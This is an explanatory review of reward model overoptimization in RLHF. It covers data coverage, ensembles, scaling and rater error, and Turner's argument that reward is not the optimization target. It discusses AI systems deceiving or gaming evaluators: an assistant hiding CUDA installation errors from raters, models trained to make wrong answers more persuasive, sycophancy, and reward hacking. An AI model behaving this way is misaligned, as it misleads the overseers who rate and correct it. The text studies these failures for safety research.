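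Shi and colleagues' result still holds. Comparisons sampled from the starting policy would include the rare answer about once in 50,000, so unlimited comparisons would correct its score. Their theorem holds the starting policy constant and lets the data grow until even the rarest answer has appeared many times. Fluri and colleagues instead set the error level first, then consider distributions in which some answers are rarer still.

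The second situation is closer to practice for language models. A language model gives a very small probability to almost every possible text, so any dataset will include only a tiny fraction of the answers that training could make common. The reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. The unlimited-data result shows that the gap does not follow from the meaning of "proxy", but it gives developers little reassurance about any dataset they could collect.

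### What accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. If those comparisons come from the same source as the training data, the test won't reveal that source's gaps or errors.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature and scores the outputs 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The starting system produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. On pairs of different outputs from this system, the reward model is right 92% of the time. Moderate optimization raises average acceptability from 0.74 to about 0.86, but very strong optimization converges on the third output and lowers it to 0.4.

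A reward model that wrongly ranks the second output above the first but correctly ranks the third last has an accuracy of under 8% on the same test. Strong optimization against it yields an acceptability of 0.6, which is better than the result from the model with 92% accuracy. Accuracy weights each mistake by how common the pair is in the test, while the result of strong optimization depends on which output the model ranks highest.

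Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how much this matters with real models. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For every pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the share of the possible improvement achieved by a policy trained on the proxy.

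The correlation between reward model accuracy and policy outcomes was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. If the relationship is linear, accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variation in outcomes under best-of-n and 41% under PPO. Wen and colleagues call this a weak relationship, which seems harsh for best-of-n. But they also found that policies trained on equally accurate reward models could turn out quite differently, which matters to a developer choosing between two good reward models.

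Their further tests point to coverage as part of the explanation. Accuracy predicted best-of-n outcomes most closely when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and PPO outcomes most closely when it compared excellent answers with middling ones. PPO pushes the policy further, so its outcome depends on whether the reward model can still judge answers near the top of the range. Testing on answers from the model about to be trained gave no consistent improvement, which is not very surprising, because optimization had not yet changed that model. Collecting more answers per prompt did make the test more informative, even with the same labeling budget.

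### Fresh comparisons from the trained policy

If the gap arises because the data don't cover some answers, comparisons of the trained policy's own answers should help. Iterated RLHF repeats the whole process with such comparisons in each round.

Gao and colleagues derived a prediction for this from their formula. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with the same α and β each time. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and adding up all k rounds gives

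d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit of iterating for k rounds is βd · log k, which grows more slowly as k increases. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and going from three to four adds 0.29βd.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round the gold model labeled answers to 1,000 instructions. After the first round, pushing the policy beyond a KL distance of about 200 drove the gold score below its starting level. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at large distances. The improvement flattened out after about three rounds, roughly in line with the logarithm, and a little overoptimization remained.

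The best method pooled the comparisons from all rounds, so by the end it also had four times as much data. Its success alone doesn't show whether better coverage or a larger dataset helped. Another version trained each round on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, no more than the first round had, and it also avoided the collapse. So the source of the comparisons mattered, not just their number, and pooling them improved the results further.

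Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of learned scores with the distribution of gold scores. In every round, the two distributions grew closer as the policy's answers became more like those in the training data, then moved apart as its answers went beyond that data. We would expect this if the reward model is reliable near its training data and unreliable elsewhere.

The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Policies that restarted from the original model did best. Policies that continued from the previous round did worst because they kept the flaws they had already learned, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' formula, even though the formula also describes a policy that continues from round to round. The formula divides a single training run into short steps,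 whereas Wolf and colleagues ran a full course of training in each round, long enough to overoptimize before new comparisons arrived. Collecting the comparisons earlier might have avoided the damage.

The models in this study are very small by current standards, and 1,000 comparisons is fewer than Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to learn much, so the first round was bound to look bad. The result is good evidence that fresh comparisons help, but four rounds of such small datasets can't show that the remaining overoptimization is permanent.

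### Disagreement as a sign of missing data

Developers can't always collect new comparisons, and they may want to know which answers' scores the existing ones don't determine. Ensembles can help identify these answers. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles whose five members differed only in their random seeds, so where the members disagree strongly about an answer, the data probably haven't determined its score.

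When the policy optimized the average of the five scores, the disagreement among them almost tripled during training with clean labels. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the disagreement started much higher and grew to about 2.5 times its initial level. So optimization was moving the policy toward answers whose scores the comparisons only weakly constrained. With the noisy labels, subtracting a penalty for disagreement held the increase to about 20%.

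Averaging the ensemble members' scores didn't stop the gold score from declining in best-of-n with noisy labels, because one member that badly overrates an answer can pull the average up. The cautious versions avoided this decline. Compared with optimizing a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final best-of-n gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. They also helped when Coste and colleagues enlarged the reward models or the dataset.

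Disagreement between ensemble members can only reveal errors that they don't share. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which compares overoptimization to companies exploiting a regulator, cites two studies in which ensemble members with the same pretraining made correlated errors, and another in which reward models trained on the same preferences inherited different values from their pretraining. Where the comparisons don't determine the reward, the pretrained model seems to fill it in, and five copies of one pretrained model may fill it in the same way. All members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles started from a single pretrained model, so their results probably depend on those members' errors being mostly independent.

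### How far more comparisons go

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy.

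This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), at 99.0%, and the data for these proxies weren't enough to distinguish the two. In both cases, improvement becomes very slow because each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of comparisons.

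Their theoretical model suggests why. It treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a policy knows nothing about any of the others. The most it can do is to pick the best relevant answer among those it has information about, and the best of many normal draws improves only slowly with their number. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward over the starting policy is at most

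σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL distance. When pM is 1,000, data allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. A thousand times as many comparisons raise this to 5.4. The part with K gives a gain that at first grows in proportion to d, as it does in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves.

Random label noise had little effect. In one version, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, so about a third disagreed with the gold ranking. The slow growth remained, though the fit was slightly worse. In theory too, noise lowers the gain their method guarantees but does not change how that gain depends on M, because errors in many comparisons average out.

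The experiment's design limits what it can show about coverage. Aouad and colleagues increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Their curve therefore measures mainly how well a reward model generalizes to new prompts, and is less informative about rare answers to a familiar one. They also didn't train any policies. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, which excludes the strange answers that PPO might find after thousands of updates. They leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

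Aouad and colleagues warn that moving the policy too far for the amount of data risks overoptimization, but in their theoretical model the true reward levels off and need not fall. The reward model in their proof gives each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons. An answer that nobody has compared gets the average score, however unusual it is. Under this reward model, a policy's expected learned reward equals its expected true reward, so raising one raises the other.

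Limited data therefore limits improvement, but a decline also requires a reward model that gives high scores to answers about which the comparisons provide little information. The penalty for disagreement in Coste and colleagues' ensembles is a rough way to lower those scores. Aouad and colleagues also mention a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data meet a coverage condition. In practice, nobody can calculate the ideal expected reward for a language model's answers, because that would require knowing in advance how true rewards are distributed and having labels that differ from the true reward only by random noise.

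## What rater error contributes

The theorems about unlimited data and the gold-model experiments both leave out systematic rater error. Whether more comparisons help depends on whether raters' mistakes about which answer is better are random or systematic.

### Slips and biases

Suppose answer A is truly 1 point better than answer B, so that by the Bradley–Terry formula raters choose A 73% of the time. Now suppose they also click the wrong button in 10% of comparisons. A's share falls to 68.5%, and with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns a difference of 0.78 instead of 1. In general, if raters flip a share ε of their labels at random, an answer that would have won with probability p wins with probability

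1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

This is above one half whenever p is, as long as ε is below one half. Slips therefore shrink the learned differences without reversing them. Large differences shrink more. A true difference of 5 becomes 2.14, because with 10% slips no answer can win more than 90% of its comparisons. Since smaller reward differences act much like a larger KL penalty, the policy improves less at a given β.

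Slips can still reverse a ranking in a small sample. B wins at least 6 of 10 comparisons about 3% of the time without slips and 6% with them. B almost never wins a majority of 100 comparisons.

When raters have a consistent bias, more data makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong ranking. Suppose raters never click the wrong button but overrate B by 1.5 points because it sounds confident. Their judgments then put B half a point ahead, and they choose A only 38% of the time. In a sample of 10 comparisons, A wins at least 6 about 13% of the time by luck, which leads the reward model to the right ranking. In a sample of 100, A wins a majority less than 1% of the time.

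Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove more generally, in *Distributional Preference Learning*, that if the noise in raters' judgments is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, then with unlimited comparisons the reward model ranks answers by their average utility to the raters. But real mistakes often depend on the answer, because some answers are easier to misjudge.

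### What raters cannot see

A rater who judges an AI system's work may see only a log or a final message. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a rater who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares outcomes by their apparent reward, which is the reward the rater estimates they earned. They prove that if each outcome always produces the same observations, RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy with the highest apparent reward.

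They define two ways in which such a policy can go wrong, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the policy's results by more on average, and its apparent reward is higher.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the policy's results by less on average, but its true reward is lower.

Overjustification can be harmful even though it leaves raters better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student spending a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

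If RLHF prefers some policy to the truly best one, raters must, on average, overestimate that policy's reward more than the best policy's, underestimate it less, or both. This is because a policy's average apparent reward equals its average true reward plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, and the chosen policy has a higher apparent reward than the best policy but a lower true reward.

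In one of their examples, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. It can add a command that hides error messages. The rater reads only the log. If the log mentions only the driver, the assistant may have hidden a failed CUDA installation or never tried to install CUDA. Suppose the rater considers these equally likely.

| What happened after the driver installation | True reward | Apparent reward |
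|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| No attempt to install CUDA | 1 | −2 |

If the installation works half the time, an assistant that shows errors has an average true and apparent reward of 3.5. An assistant that hides errors has an average true reward of 3 but an apparent reward of 4.5, so RLHF selects it, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

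More suspicious raters would prevent this, but they can cause the other problem. With these rewards, hiding errors no longer raises the apparent reward once the rater thinks the probability that a short log hides a failure is above 5/6. Suppose the rater puts that probability at 90% and the installation works only 10% of the time. The best policy is then to stop after the driver, for a true reward of 1, but the rater estimates its reward as −4.4. Openly attempting the installation has a true and apparent reward of −2.5, so RLHF selects an attempt that will probably fail, because attempting it openly shows the rater that the assistant isn't hiding a failure.

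The mistake comes from the rater's beliefs as well as the missing information. Lang and colleagues note that if a rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true reward would agree on average. A rater who knew that the assistant always hid failures would read the short log correctly, and the hiding policy's apparent reward would fall to 3. Real raters lack this knowledge, and the policy changes during training.

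Developers could also build the rater's limited view into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four, and the corrected method chose the right one in three. The raters were artificial, and the method was given their exact beliefs, which no developer would know. The simulations are good evidence that the mechanism works as described, but they don't show how common it is.

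### Wrong answers that persuade

Even raters who have all the relevant material may lack the time or skill to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two tasks for which they could determine the correct answer independently. (A different team, also led by a Wen, studied reward model accuracy.)

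In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter language model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The team trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. One was trained on people's evaluations of arguments for this task, and the other on the general preferences of users of a public chatbot comparison site. In the second task, another model of the same size wrote programs. There were too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so the team rewarded each program for passing the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because their pilot raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

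The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, without telling them which outputs came from a trained model. The judges had three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct decisions.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
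|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely changed. The team found that the trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the judges' own tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but the judge caught the mistake only in the untrained model's program.

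Wen and colleagues checked other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the setting, made more errors after training, so a few gullible people could not account for the result. Judges also spent no less time on the trained models' outputs. When they trained the models on actual correctness instead, correctness rose, and judges' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

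However, these results are in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that much of the effect may come from major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still write, in a forum version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people and that this has happened in production systems. A commenter on another copy, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports Wen's defense that the setup is realistic but doesn't find it convincing.

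The failed replication covers only one setting, but it makes the percentages in the table unreliable as estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. The question-answering task also had a weakness unrelated to the code. Judges had three minutes to work with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take most people around 15 minutes to read. Even before training, judges chose the wrong one of two options more than 40% of the time, which is close to guessing.

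If the effect is real, it limits a remedy that works well for missing data, which is to collect fresh comparisons of the trained policy's answers. These comparisons correct the reward model when raters can recognize the bad answers. But if training has produced answers that raters wrongly approve of, raters will repeat the error in the fresh comparisons. Developers who spot-check outputs may miss it for the same reason.

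### Means mistaken for ends

A reward model can also learn the wrong thing from raters who choose sensibly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her choice alone doesn't show which is true, but a helpful assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

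The same ambiguity arises when raters compare short clips of an agent's behavior. The usual formula assumes that raters add up the reward within each clip. But people also care about where a clip leaves the agent, so they may prefer one that ends close to the goal even if nothing valuable has happened yet. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* models raters who add the reward they expect after the clip to the reward within it. It proves that if raters compare single steps, and the comparisons connect all the situations the agent can be in, the reward learned from unlimited data equals that sum plus a constant.

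The paper's main example has three states. The earlier example of an agent that lingers at a useful intermediate stage is a version of it. The agent moves from a waiting state worth 0 to an intermediate state worth −1, then to a goal worth M, and then back to the waiting state. Suppose M is 20 and the agent needs 15 steps on average to leave the waiting state. A round trip then takes 17 steps and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step.

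Now suppose the reward model has learned expected future reward. If it assigns 0 to the waiting state, it assigns 16.8 to the intermediate state and 18.9 to the goal. A round trip yields a learned reward of 2.1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state yields 16.8 per step. The agent that maximizes learned reward therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average possible in this environment.

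Some evidence of this comes from a 2018 experiment, described in the paper, in which Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a learned reward. To complete the level, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder instead of continuing. The paper also gives a more practical, hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive–compulsive disorder. If the reward model has learned to reward short periods without compulsive behavior, the therapist may keep producing those and never cure the patient, because a cured patient brings no further reward.

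This failure can occur only if the agent can return to the intermediate stage many times, so it is a greater concern for systems that act over many steps than for a chatbot that gives one answer. The theorem also assumes that raters judge future prospects perfectly. With longer clips, the learned reward mixes true reward with expected future reward, but the earlier example showed that even a small share of expected future reward can be enough to cause the failure.

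Some kinds of forward-looking judgment leave the optimal policy unchanged if the reward model learns them exactly. The paper cites a 2024 result by Knox and colleagues that shows this for raters who judge how good each action is compared with the best available one. In their experiments, though, agents trained on approximate versions of these judgments did poorly.

In these cases the error comes from the formula developers use to interpret raters' choices, not from any mistake raters make about what they want. More comparisons can't correct it, but a better formula might, if it separated what raters value from what they expect to lead to it.

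### Pooling raters who disagree

Developers usually combine comparisons from many raters without giving the reward model each rater's identity. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this missing information hidden context. Hidden context can also include the instructions a rater was following, or anything else that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model.

They prove that when the data compare every pair of answers equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the others on average. The reason is visible in the fitting procedure. Write p(a, b) for the share of raters who prefer a to b. Without the small regularization term that the proof includes, the best fit satisfies, for every answer a,

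Σ_b σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

The left side is the total number of wins the model predicts for a against all the other answers, and the right side is the total in the data. Since the left side grows with r̂(a), answers that win more often get higher scores.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 point from seeing the information, while the other 20% each gain 10 points. Including the information benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but answers that include it win only 20% of comparisons, and the reward model scores them 1.4 points below answers that leave it out.

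Unlimited comparisons wouldn't help, because they show which answer each rater prefers but not by how much. If the low-income students gained 2 points instead of 10, the average would be −0.4, and the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone.

The Borda count can also rank an answer that would win a majority against every other answer below another, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C three votes to two. But B beats C unanimously, so B wins 70% of its comparisons while A wins 60%, and the reward model therefore scores B highest.

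This gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three who prefer A pretend that B is the worst answer, A gets the highest score. The ranking also depends on which answers the data include. Without C, the reward model would rank A above B.

Choosing B may not be an error. Two raters rank A last, while everyone ranks B first or second, so B may be the better compromise. Whether the learned ranking is wrong depends on how developers want to weigh the raters' interests. The Pell Grant case is clearer, because one answer greatly helps some students and only slightly disadvantages the rest.

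Pooling judgments can also turn noise into a systematic error. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options with average utilities between 0 and 1. Raters always agreed about options below 0.8. For each option above 0.8, half of the judgments put its utility at zero and half at twice the average. These errors cancel in the average but not in comparisons. By the Borda count, an option with an average utility of 0.9 ranks level with one at 0.4, because it loses to every option below 0.8 in half of the judgments. The learned scores closely matched the Borda count.

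To test the effect on real data, they used comparisons for which Anthropic had asked some raters to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each set of comparisons and on both combined, then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

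The researchers also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where the data disagree. Using a score from the bottom of that range reduced the rate to 13.4% for the better of two versions, a large improvement from the same comparison data. That version's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. However, the researchers measured only the reward models' choices and did not train chatbots on them.

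### Length and flattery

People often complain that chatbots' answers are too long and sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear. Both faults could come from raters who reward them. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved of flawed answers because the answers were assertive, sycophantic or verbose.

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a reward based only on length, the number of words divided by 100. A gold reward model's score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell steadily. Penalizing repetition made the decline smaller. When the reward also measured whether the answer was relevant to the question, the gold score rose reliably. Rewarding relevance without length didn't achieve this, so the gold model did reward some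 length.

A reward model's preference for length doesn't have to come from rater error. In Gao and colleagues' example, the reward model learned it from data in which longer answers really were better, which would be a coverage problem. It would be rater error if people preferred padded answers to equally good shorter ones. Kim and Seo's experiment can't distinguish these two causes, because their gold model had learned from AI feedback and no human raters took part.

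To separate them, developers could ask raters to compare a good answer with a padded version of it. For sycophancy, they could use the earlier test of showing raters which answers are correct and asking again. Sycophancy is harder to explain as a coverage problem when raters choose answers in the data that are clearly wrong.

Raters also differ in how much surface qualities sway them. Kim and Seo cite a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues in which crowd workers often judged answers by qualities like conciseness and specificity, while experts paid more attention to whether they were factual and complete. If that finding holds, developers can reduce this error by changing who rates the answers.

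### Whether better judging would close the gap

More data from the same raters under the same procedure would not remove any of these systematic errors, so the training view is incomplete if the only causes it includes are finite data and optimization. But the errors don't follow from the meaning of "proxy" either. In the CUDA example, raters who saw the full record would prefer the assistant that shows its errors, and the same kind of reward model would learn that preference while still being a proxy for the true reward.

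A defender of the construction view can reply that this works only while someone can provide the full record and understand it. As AI systems take on longer and more technical work, raters will have to rely more on signs of quality, and strong training will produce outputs that show those signs but lack the quality. Some rater error would then be unavoidable, however much developers spent on better judging.

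Lang and colleagues provide some support for this. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant turned off error messages. The rater's comparisons therefore determine only an average of the rewards for those two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. If the rater considers them equally likely, adding 100 points to one reward and subtracting 100 from the other doesn't change any comparison. If the reward for hiding errors were the one raised, the assistant would learn to hide them. This ambiguity remains even if the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly, and it explains the one simulated case in which the corrected method failed. But in a similar installation task, the feedback determined the reward completely, so partial observation doesn't always leave such an ambiguity.

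Spizzirri argues more broadly that no amount of behavioral data can settle what people ought to choose, because the same recorded choice may express a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim or a misunderstanding. Like the identification problem, this argument applies just as much to answers that anyone can check, so it doesn't support the claim that rater error must grow as systems become more capable.

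Developers may also be able to help raters check more. Wen and colleagues list several proposals, including AI systems that criticize an answer, write tests for a program, break a task into smaller parts, or debate each other in front of a judge. They note that most studies of these methods haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here. An AI assistant that learned from the same raters may also miss the errors they miss. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgments based on partial information with a few based on full information, which are harder to get. This would at least show how often the judgments based on partial information are wrong.

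How much error is unavoidable also depends on the task, because some work is hard to produce but easy to check. A sound proof checker can verify a formal proof that no human rater could follow. No comparable checker exists for a business strategy or a medical treatment plan, whose results may take years to appear, so the case for unavoidable error is stronger there.

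## The argument that reward shapes a policy rather than being its target

Errors in the learned reward r̂ do harm only through how training on r̂ changes the policy. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a policy during training and is usually not something the finished policy pursues. He disputes the common view that the trained model wants a high score and so looks for answers that r̂ overrates.

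Overoptimization depends very little on what the policy pursues. The gap between learned and true reward may therefore still be worrying if he is right, even though a policy that doesn't pursue r̂ has no reason to look for its errors.

### Three claims about reward

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task done to the task done without reward. In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), he divides his position into three claims:

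1. Reward is not by definition what a trained agent optimizes.
2. In realistic settings, reward functions don't represent goals.
3. Systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize the reward signal.

The claim about definitions is that training an agent on reward doesn't logically entail that the agent optimizes reward. The claim about goals concerns how to interpret a reward function. Only the last claim is a prediction, and Turner says the other two would still hold if it proved false.

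Turner wrote the original essay because he thought many researchers took the opposite view for granted. A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". He thinks people slide from this description of the problem to a belief about what the trained agent is trying to do. He says he believed it himself, even after a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning.

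### What reward does in a policy gradient

Turner's argument starts from the way common training algorithms use reward. PPO belongs to a family called policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's parameters θ to raise the policy's average reward. For a single prompt and without the KL penalty, that average is the sum of π_θ(y) · r̂(y) over all answers y. Changing θ changes the probabilities but not the scores. Since the gradient of π_θ(y) is π_θ(y) times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of the average is

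∇ E[r̂(y)] = E[r̂(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y)]

The algorithm can estimate this from samples. It draws an answer y, finds the change in parameters that would make y more probable, and moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to r̂(y). Most versions first subtract a baseline b, such as the average score, which gives the update

θ ← θ + α · (r̂(y) − b) · ∇ log π_θ(y)

Here α is the learning rate. A fixed baseline doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities sum to one, which makes the average of ∇ log π_θ(y) zero. But it makes the updates less noisy. PPO also limits how far the policy can move at once.

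Suppose a robot has one parameter, z, and puts trash in the bin with probability σ(z), currently 20%. The robot then puts some trash in the bin. With no baseline and a learning rate of 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the probability to 27%, a reward of 2 raises it to 36%, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. Doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

In the update, reward multiplies a change that makes the sampled behavior more or less likely. The policy doesn't receive the reward as an input, and the update doesn't require the network to represent it. Turner describes this as reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent. He first wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew that as a general statement and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

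### Pizza and the trash robot

Turner illustrates the argument with a person who eats pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These might include "the pizza shop is nearby" or a habit of taking out a wallet at a cash register. Few of them are about reward, so the person becomes more likely to go for pizza without coming to care about reward itself. Someone who had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" would have that thought strengthened too, and could gradually become a reward optimizer. Turner accepts that this can happen but sees no reason to expect it by default.

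Turner's other case is an AI system whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash away. Each press strengthens whatever the system was computing at the time, which probably concerned trash. The system may later learn that the button has this effect. Turner asks why it would then press the button itself, since training has never strengthened decisions made in order to get the button pressed. If the system cares about clean rooms, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the system to care about something else.

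Turner responds to the suggestion that an early agent might think about reward and have those thoughts strengthened by imagining that the robot works in a room with blue walls. It could in principle put trash away because it expects this to lead to the walls being blue, but nobody considers that likely. He asks why the hypothesis about reward deserves more attention than the one about blue walls.

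Turner also discusses theorems guaranteeing that some algorithms converge to a policy with the highest possible reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, passes the value of each rewarding outcome back to every situation that can lead to it. If drugs on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the resulting policy would travel there to take them. Turner replies that real training doesn't meet the conditions these guarantees require. A policy gradient directly strengthens an action only after the policy has tried it. If an answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each sample, a million samples have only about a 0.1% chance of including it.

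The last point is weaker for language models than for an agent that stores a separate entry for every action. A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so strengthening one answer can make similar ones more likely, including some it has never given.

### The argument from selection

Turner argues that training doesn't necessarily produce agents that care about reward, even though it keeps changes that raise reward. If selecting for something guaranteed agents that optimize it, evolution would have produced people who care about genetic fitness. Instead, people care about food, friends and children, and rarely about fitness as such.

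He adds that selecting for reward in training also selects, equally strongly, for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then agents that pursue reward, the goal, or red things do equally well, and training selects for all three equally.

This reply depends on the three remaining correlated throughout training. In overoptimization, learned reward and quality diverge, and training no longer selects for quality. That doesn't show that the policy pursues reward, because the policy may have learned a feature that r̂ scores highly, such as length or a confident tone. But fewer simple features will match r̂ everywhere as training gets longer and the tasks more varied. Turner acknowledges part of this, writing that a broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking because reward is common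 to all of them. He adds that such training selects equally for agents that simply do the rewarded tasks.

### Systems that plan

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient algorithms, which don't use a model of the environment to predict the consequences of actions. Critics think this restriction leaves out the systems that matter most. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a forum request for theorems on the question, attributes to the writer Gwern the view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

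Gwern's main example is AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess. A neural network estimates how good each position is, and a search procedure uses those estimates to explore future moves. As the search goes deeper, actual wins and losses replace more of the estimates. The program will then give up pieces or territory if that makes winning more likely, even if capturing pieces usually helped in training. On this view, the network only reduces the amount of search needed, and the whole system optimizes reward.

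Turner replies that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from the network, which still plays very well without search. He would call a planning system reward-driven only if most of its optimization came from searching on reward directly. A planner with limited time relies on learned value estimates for futures it can't follow to the end, and those estimates may be wrong. But more search would correct them toward the real reward, which supports Gwern's description of the system's tendency.

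Steve Byrnes, whom Turner quotes, had already complained that even experts "sloppily talk as if" planning agents choose plans to maximize future reward. When a planning agent evaluates a possible future, it often uses a learned value function, not the reward function. So "planning toward reward" can mean planning to maximize either the reward or the value function's estimate of it, and the difference matters when the value function is out of date or mistaken.

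In expert iteration, the system finds better outputs by searching, or by generating many and keeping the best, and then trains a network to imitate them. Reward, or an estimate of it, directly determines which outputs the system keeps, but the network may again acquire only habits.

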